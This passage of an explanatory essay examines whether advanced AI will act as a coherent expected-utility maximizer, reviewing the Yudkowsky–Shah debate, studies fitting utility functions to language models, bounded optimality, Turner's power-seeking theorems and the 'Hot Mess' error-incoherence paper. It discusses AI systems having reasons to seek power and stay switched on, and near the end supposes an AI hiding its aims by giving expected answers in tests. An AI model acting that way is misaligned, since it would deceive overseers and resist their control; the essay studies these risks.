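In a later comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that Shah's objection misses how the coherence argument applies to real systems. Reward in reinforcement learning is nearly always based on later outcomes, so a system that pays to trade in circles, like the pizza eater, will score worse than one that keeps what it has. Such a system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain these circles, but training would remove it. Yudkowsky thinks evolution did much the same to animals, which mostly behave in daily life as if they ranked their desires.

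A reply to the comment divides the argument into two premises: that the AI cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things such as gathering resources. Facts about training support the first premise, but the coherence theorems do not. The commenter also expects powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, but complains that Yudkowsky assumed this without argument in his earlier writing.

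To show that the premise can fail, the commenter imagines a class of teenagers trading pretend shares. They don't care about finishing with the most play money and all want the prices to show their favorite funny numbers, so they would leave easy profits untouched. Another participant in the discussion replied that the pranksters would soon go broke, leaving the market to whoever traded consistently. That is a fair point about markets, but it again relies on a process that rewards one kind of outcome, in this case having money left to trade.

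Yudkowsky's comment gives a reason to think goal-directed AI is more likely, but it doesn't repair the inference that Shah attacked. It replaces a claim about all expected-utility maximizers with a prediction about what training produces. That prediction is most convincing for systems that developers train on long tasks with a score at the end, where wasted steps hurt performance. It also depends on how well habits learned in training carry over to situations that developers never graded.

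### Fitting utility functions to language models

Shah's construction requires the whole policy in advance, so it cannot predict a choice we don't already know. A utility function is more informative if researchers can estimate it from some of an AI's choices and use it to predict others. Since 2025, several groups have tried this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

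Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which of the two the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they varied the order of the options. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

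P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

matched the observed choices as closely as possible. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues posed open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions,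 added typos to them or placed them after long passages of code.

According to the fitted values, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced this result. When they had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its answers produced a ranking of the countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 models. When they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", between 48.2% and 100% of their answers about stated preferences were neutral.

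Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They found that a model with no clear preference tends to choose the same letter whatever order the options are in, so averaging over both orders yields an even split, which they read as indifference. They also noted that a model may deny valuing some nationalities above others when asked directly, but show a bias across many comparisons. GPT-4o might therefore have been trained to give neutral answers even when it has preferences. But a forced choice can't establish that preferences are complete, because it hides any preferential gaps. To distinguish a gap from indifference, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and ask again, with a neutral answer available.

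Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the options but kept the forced choice. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with consistent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step series passed this test. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

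The test is strict, because a small dip anywhere in a series counts as a failure. If dips at the six steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean about 92% of individual steps went the right way. That is compatible with a strong overall trend, which Ajayi and colleagues also found. The results for different model sizes are harder to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. With reasoning, the rates rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but the middle model still passed more often than the largest.

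### Do fitted preferences move a model to act?

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might show only how a model answers questions about outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

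Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Zhou and Ackerman told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. They wrote two versions of the instructions for each task, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes. If preferences worked as incentives, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

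The models could do better work, and the judges could recognize it. When the instructions urged the model to make a special effort, its piece beat one written without the urging 76.8% of the time. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its piece won 61.2% of the time. Larger differences in fitted utility did not change the result, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better work than in a competition with no outcome attached.

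When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the instructions mentioned no sponsor. So the promises had some effect, which suggests that the models didn't simply disbelieve them. Disbelief would have given even an agent with strong goals no reason to try harder. Developers had probably trained models to avoid the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, which may explain why these causes affected the work when the models' own rankings did not. The experiment is good evidence that a fitted utility function need not describe what a model is trying to bring about. However, it covers only four kinds of writing task, and cost kept the researchers from testing the most advanced models of the time.

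A high rate of correct predictions about choices also does not show whether the strength of a model's preferences is consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this for judgments about another person's preferences in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In separate questions, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers. If a model says the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, then to be consistent it should say that the second would have to become $100 cheaper.

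No model's answers all fit a single set of dollar values. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, its answers to the two ways of asking clearly favored opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of the pairs.

This doesn't contradict the 94.4% accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found. Their utilities only had to predict which of two outcomes a model would choose, while Ford and colleagues required exact amounts of money to add up. The models in the Ford study were also estimating a customer's preferences instead of expressing their own, and an agent with perfectly consistent goals could still be bad at guessing what somebody else would pay. Ford and colleagues assumed that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, and they had no human answers for comparison.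 Their result is mainly a warning to developers who let a language model stand in for a customer.

Some evidence suggests that utility functions can predict a language model's actions in new situations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, while allowing for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating earlier moves and occasional lapses. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaires did not consistently predict play, but a combined model of preferences and mistakes fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. That goes beyond Shah's trivial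 construction, which cannot predict behavior in a new game. But Abels and colleagues had instructed the language models to play characters with particular priorities, so the preferences that carried over may have come from the instructions.

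## Do limits on computation keep AI systems from maximizing?

An AI that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would take more than 3,000 years to score them all. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Uncertainty makes the problem much bigger, because a plan then has to cover everything the AI might observe. If each action can have two outcomes, a plan has to cover about a million situations, and the number of possible plans has more than a million digits.

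Some methods avoid scoring plans one by one. If the world has only 1,000 possible states, a program can find the best action in every state at the last step and then work backward, which takes 200,000 evaluations. But a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, too many for this method. A maximizer also needs accurate probabilities, and Levine notes that an exact update by Bayes' rule requires summing over all the states.

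These numbers cast doubt on step 3 of the coherence argument, which claims that a sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as an expected-utility maximizer. The AI only has to behave like a maximizer and needn't calculate anything, but that doesn't help much, because if its choices matched the best plan in every situation, its design would already contain a solution to the problem that was too hard to solve. An AI can describe the world more coarsely or settle for an approximation, but then it will sometimes choose worse than a maximizer would.

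### When consistency costs more than it saves

Bales argued in 2023 that behaving as a maximizer can leave an AI worse off than the exploitation it prevents would. A money pump does harm only if someone operates it, and that person has to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. For example, someone with no access to a rare mineral can't profit from an AI's odd preferences about it. Someone determined to exploit an AI can also lie to it, threaten it or trade on better information, even if its preferences are perfectly consistent.

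Consistency takes computing power and development effort. Developers could instead spend that effort making the AI better at finance, which might save it more money than consistency would. An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to leave an inconsistency alone. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor has to lose one of these preferences, and might end up preferring A to C. The successor would then pay to trade C for A, and its designer, which prefers C to A, would see this as paying for something worse.

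Bales also points out that companies in fierce competition still let their boards vote, even though majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. A three-member board has such a cycle if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X.

The argument about costs is stronger than the argument about benefits, because an inconsistent agent can be wasteful even when no one exploits it, as the hospital administrator's choice wasted lives. Bales concludes that development will probably push AI toward approximating a maximizer, especially in situations that arise often or where exploitation is a serious risk, but that the approximation need not be close.

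### The best program for a given machine

Simon's satisficing describes how a limited agent might choose, but it gives designers no general way to find the best limited agent. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that they called bounded optimality. It applies to whole programs instead of single actions:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that machine M can run.

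Here E is the environment and U is a utility function over its possible histories. V is the utility of the history that results when M runs l in E. If the designer is unsure which environment the program will face, V is the expected utility. (Russell and Subramanian write V(l, M, E) and leave U understood.)

Chess shows the reason for judging programs rather than individual moves. A program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time under tournament rules. Having the program calculate which calculations are worth doing doesn't solve the problem in general, because that takes time too. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters, though nobody knows which. Russell (2017),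 in *Defining Intelligence*, explained that he wanted a definition of intelligence that would always have a solution.

Time often has a price. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. For tasks where every second costs the same amount c, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs the single procedure with the highest value of

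q − ct,

where q is the expected quality of the procedure's answer and t is its running time. Suppose an exhaustive search finds a delivery route worth 100 points in 60 seconds, and a quick heuristic finds one worth 90 in 2 seconds. If each second costs half a point, the search scores 100 − 30 = 70 and the heuristic scores 90 − 1 = 89. The search wins only if a second costs less than about 0.17 points.

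An uncertain deadline can have the same effect. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A procedure with quality 0.7 that takes seven seconds finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.21. A procedure with quality 0.5 that takes five seconds finishes half the time and is worth 0.25.

The best program is therefore still the one with the highest expected utility, even though it doesn't maximize expected utility in each choice. The program doesn't need to contain the utility function U, because Russell and Subramanian treat U as the designer's measure of success. A bounded-optimal program could even lose a penny in the pizza trades, if such trades were rare and the code to avoid them would slow down everything else. An observer then couldn't fit a utility function to its choices, even though no other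 program for that machine does better overall.

Better hardware changes which program is best. On a machine ten times faster, the exhaustive search for a delivery route takes 6 seconds and scores 97, while the heuristic scores 89.9. So more computing power can turn heuristic systems into maximizers on small problems, though it makes little difference on problems that grow tenfold with every step.

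### Mistakes that people can't foresee

Yudkowsky never expected a real machine to be perfectly coherent. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he gives an example of a likely lapse. An AI estimates the probability of a mathematical statement A, then later assigns a higher probability to A and B together because B is a lemma that helps prove A. These estimates are inconsistent because the probability that A and B are both true can't exceed the probability that A is true.

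He replies that people will not be able to predict any large lapse of this kind in a much smarter system. If a person could work out in advance that the AI would make a certain serious mistake, the AI could also work it out with little computation, and would remove it. He allows that an inconsistency might do so little damage that removing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of computation. He also allows that developers might run a fixed algorithm with enormous computing power and prevent it from improving itself, which could produce a powerful AI with predictable flaws.

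This is good advice for forecasters, who shouldn't count on a superhuman AI to accept the pizza trades, but it doesn't establish that the AI's choices fit a utility function. A beginner at chess can't tell where a grandmaster will go wrong, yet grandmasters do go wrong, and nobody can foresee purely random mistakes either. The reply also gives no information about what the AI wants, so Shah's objection to step 4 remains. And it applies only to systems much smarter than the people examining them. Researchers had little trouble finding inconsistencies in the preferences that language models expressed in 2026.

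### Power-seeking without maximizing

A system that relies on rules of thumb may not be safer than a maximizer. Turner's earlier theorem about agents that keep their options open covered only agents that follow the best policy for their reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to many agents that follow less than optimal policies.

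Their main example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10, and survives in the other four.

A satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two of six cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so it survives half the time. Averaged over all six cases, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer. An agent that usually picks better outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes also favors survival in four of the six cases, as does an agent that always picks the worst outcome.

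Changing their settings can redirect all of these agents. Whenever a set of utilities makes an agent favor death, swapping the utilities of death and either fruit makes it favor survival. Because there are two fruits, at least twice as many settings favor survival as favor death. If survival opened 500 times as many comparable outcomes, at least 500 times as many settings would favor it. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. They count survival as a form of power because a dead player has no options left.

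The theorem assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random. Limited ability can therefore make a system harmless, even though merely failing to maximize does not. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding items elsewhere cannot get it to leave. A better explorer can learn to go wherever the reward is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and so more inclined to seek power.

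They count possible settings, however, and developers don't choose settings at random, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that any particular AI will seek power. It is also less worrying for an agent whose settings favor certain movements regardless of their results, like the twitching robot. Still, an AI that stops far short of maximizing can have the same reasons to stay switched on, so falling short of maximizing is not reassuring in itself.

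### Do models repeat their mistakes?

Limited systems might also fail in no consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models go wrong by systematically pursuing something unintended or by behaving erratically. They did the research in the summer of 2025 in a fellowship program run by the AI company Anthropic. Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

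error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the average of the model's repeated answers. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with the variance and the error each added up over all the questions first. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and a model whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

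Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would want to survive. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They note that these models were at the frontier only at the time of the research, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

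The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the greater the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern by itself, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. One critic suggested another explanation, that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to a wider range of answers than a short one, whichever model writes it.

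Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected statistically, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

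Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes more accurate and more consistent. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100. An old model answers 85 half the time and 95 the other half, so its average is 90, its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 25. A new model answers 94 or 102 equally often, so its average is 98, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 16. The total error falls from 125 to 20, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80% because squared bias falls faster than variance.

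### Consistent errors and consistent goals

In February 2026, the LessWrong essay *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that this measure has little to do with whether an AI coherently pursues goals. A model with almost no error could still score close to 1, which would be no reassurance about its goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent. The essay also disputed the emphasis on cases where larger models did worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell as models got larger in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest group.

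One of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Hägele and colleagues then changed the term to "error incoherence" in their blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". They also softened their claims about the implications for safety, though they still see the results as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. One of them defended the measure by arguing that an AI whose errors vary is less likely to pursue the same unintended goal from one attempt to the next.

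The coherence argument is about preferences, which error-incoherence does not measure. A trader that loses a penny in the pizza trades every time has cyclic preferences but an error-incoherence of 0, while an agent with a perfectly consistent utility function and poor eyesight could score close to 1. Bias is no better as a measure of wrong goals, because a model may fail the same way every time for lack of skill. An AI that hid its real aims would try to give the expected answers during a test, so the errors that researchers measured might be unintentional.

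Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure hidden or open-ended goals well, because measuring bias requires a known target. They also worry about developers training a model toward the wrong target. As such a model improves, it hits the training target more consistently, and most of its remaining error, judged by what the developers wanted, is bias.
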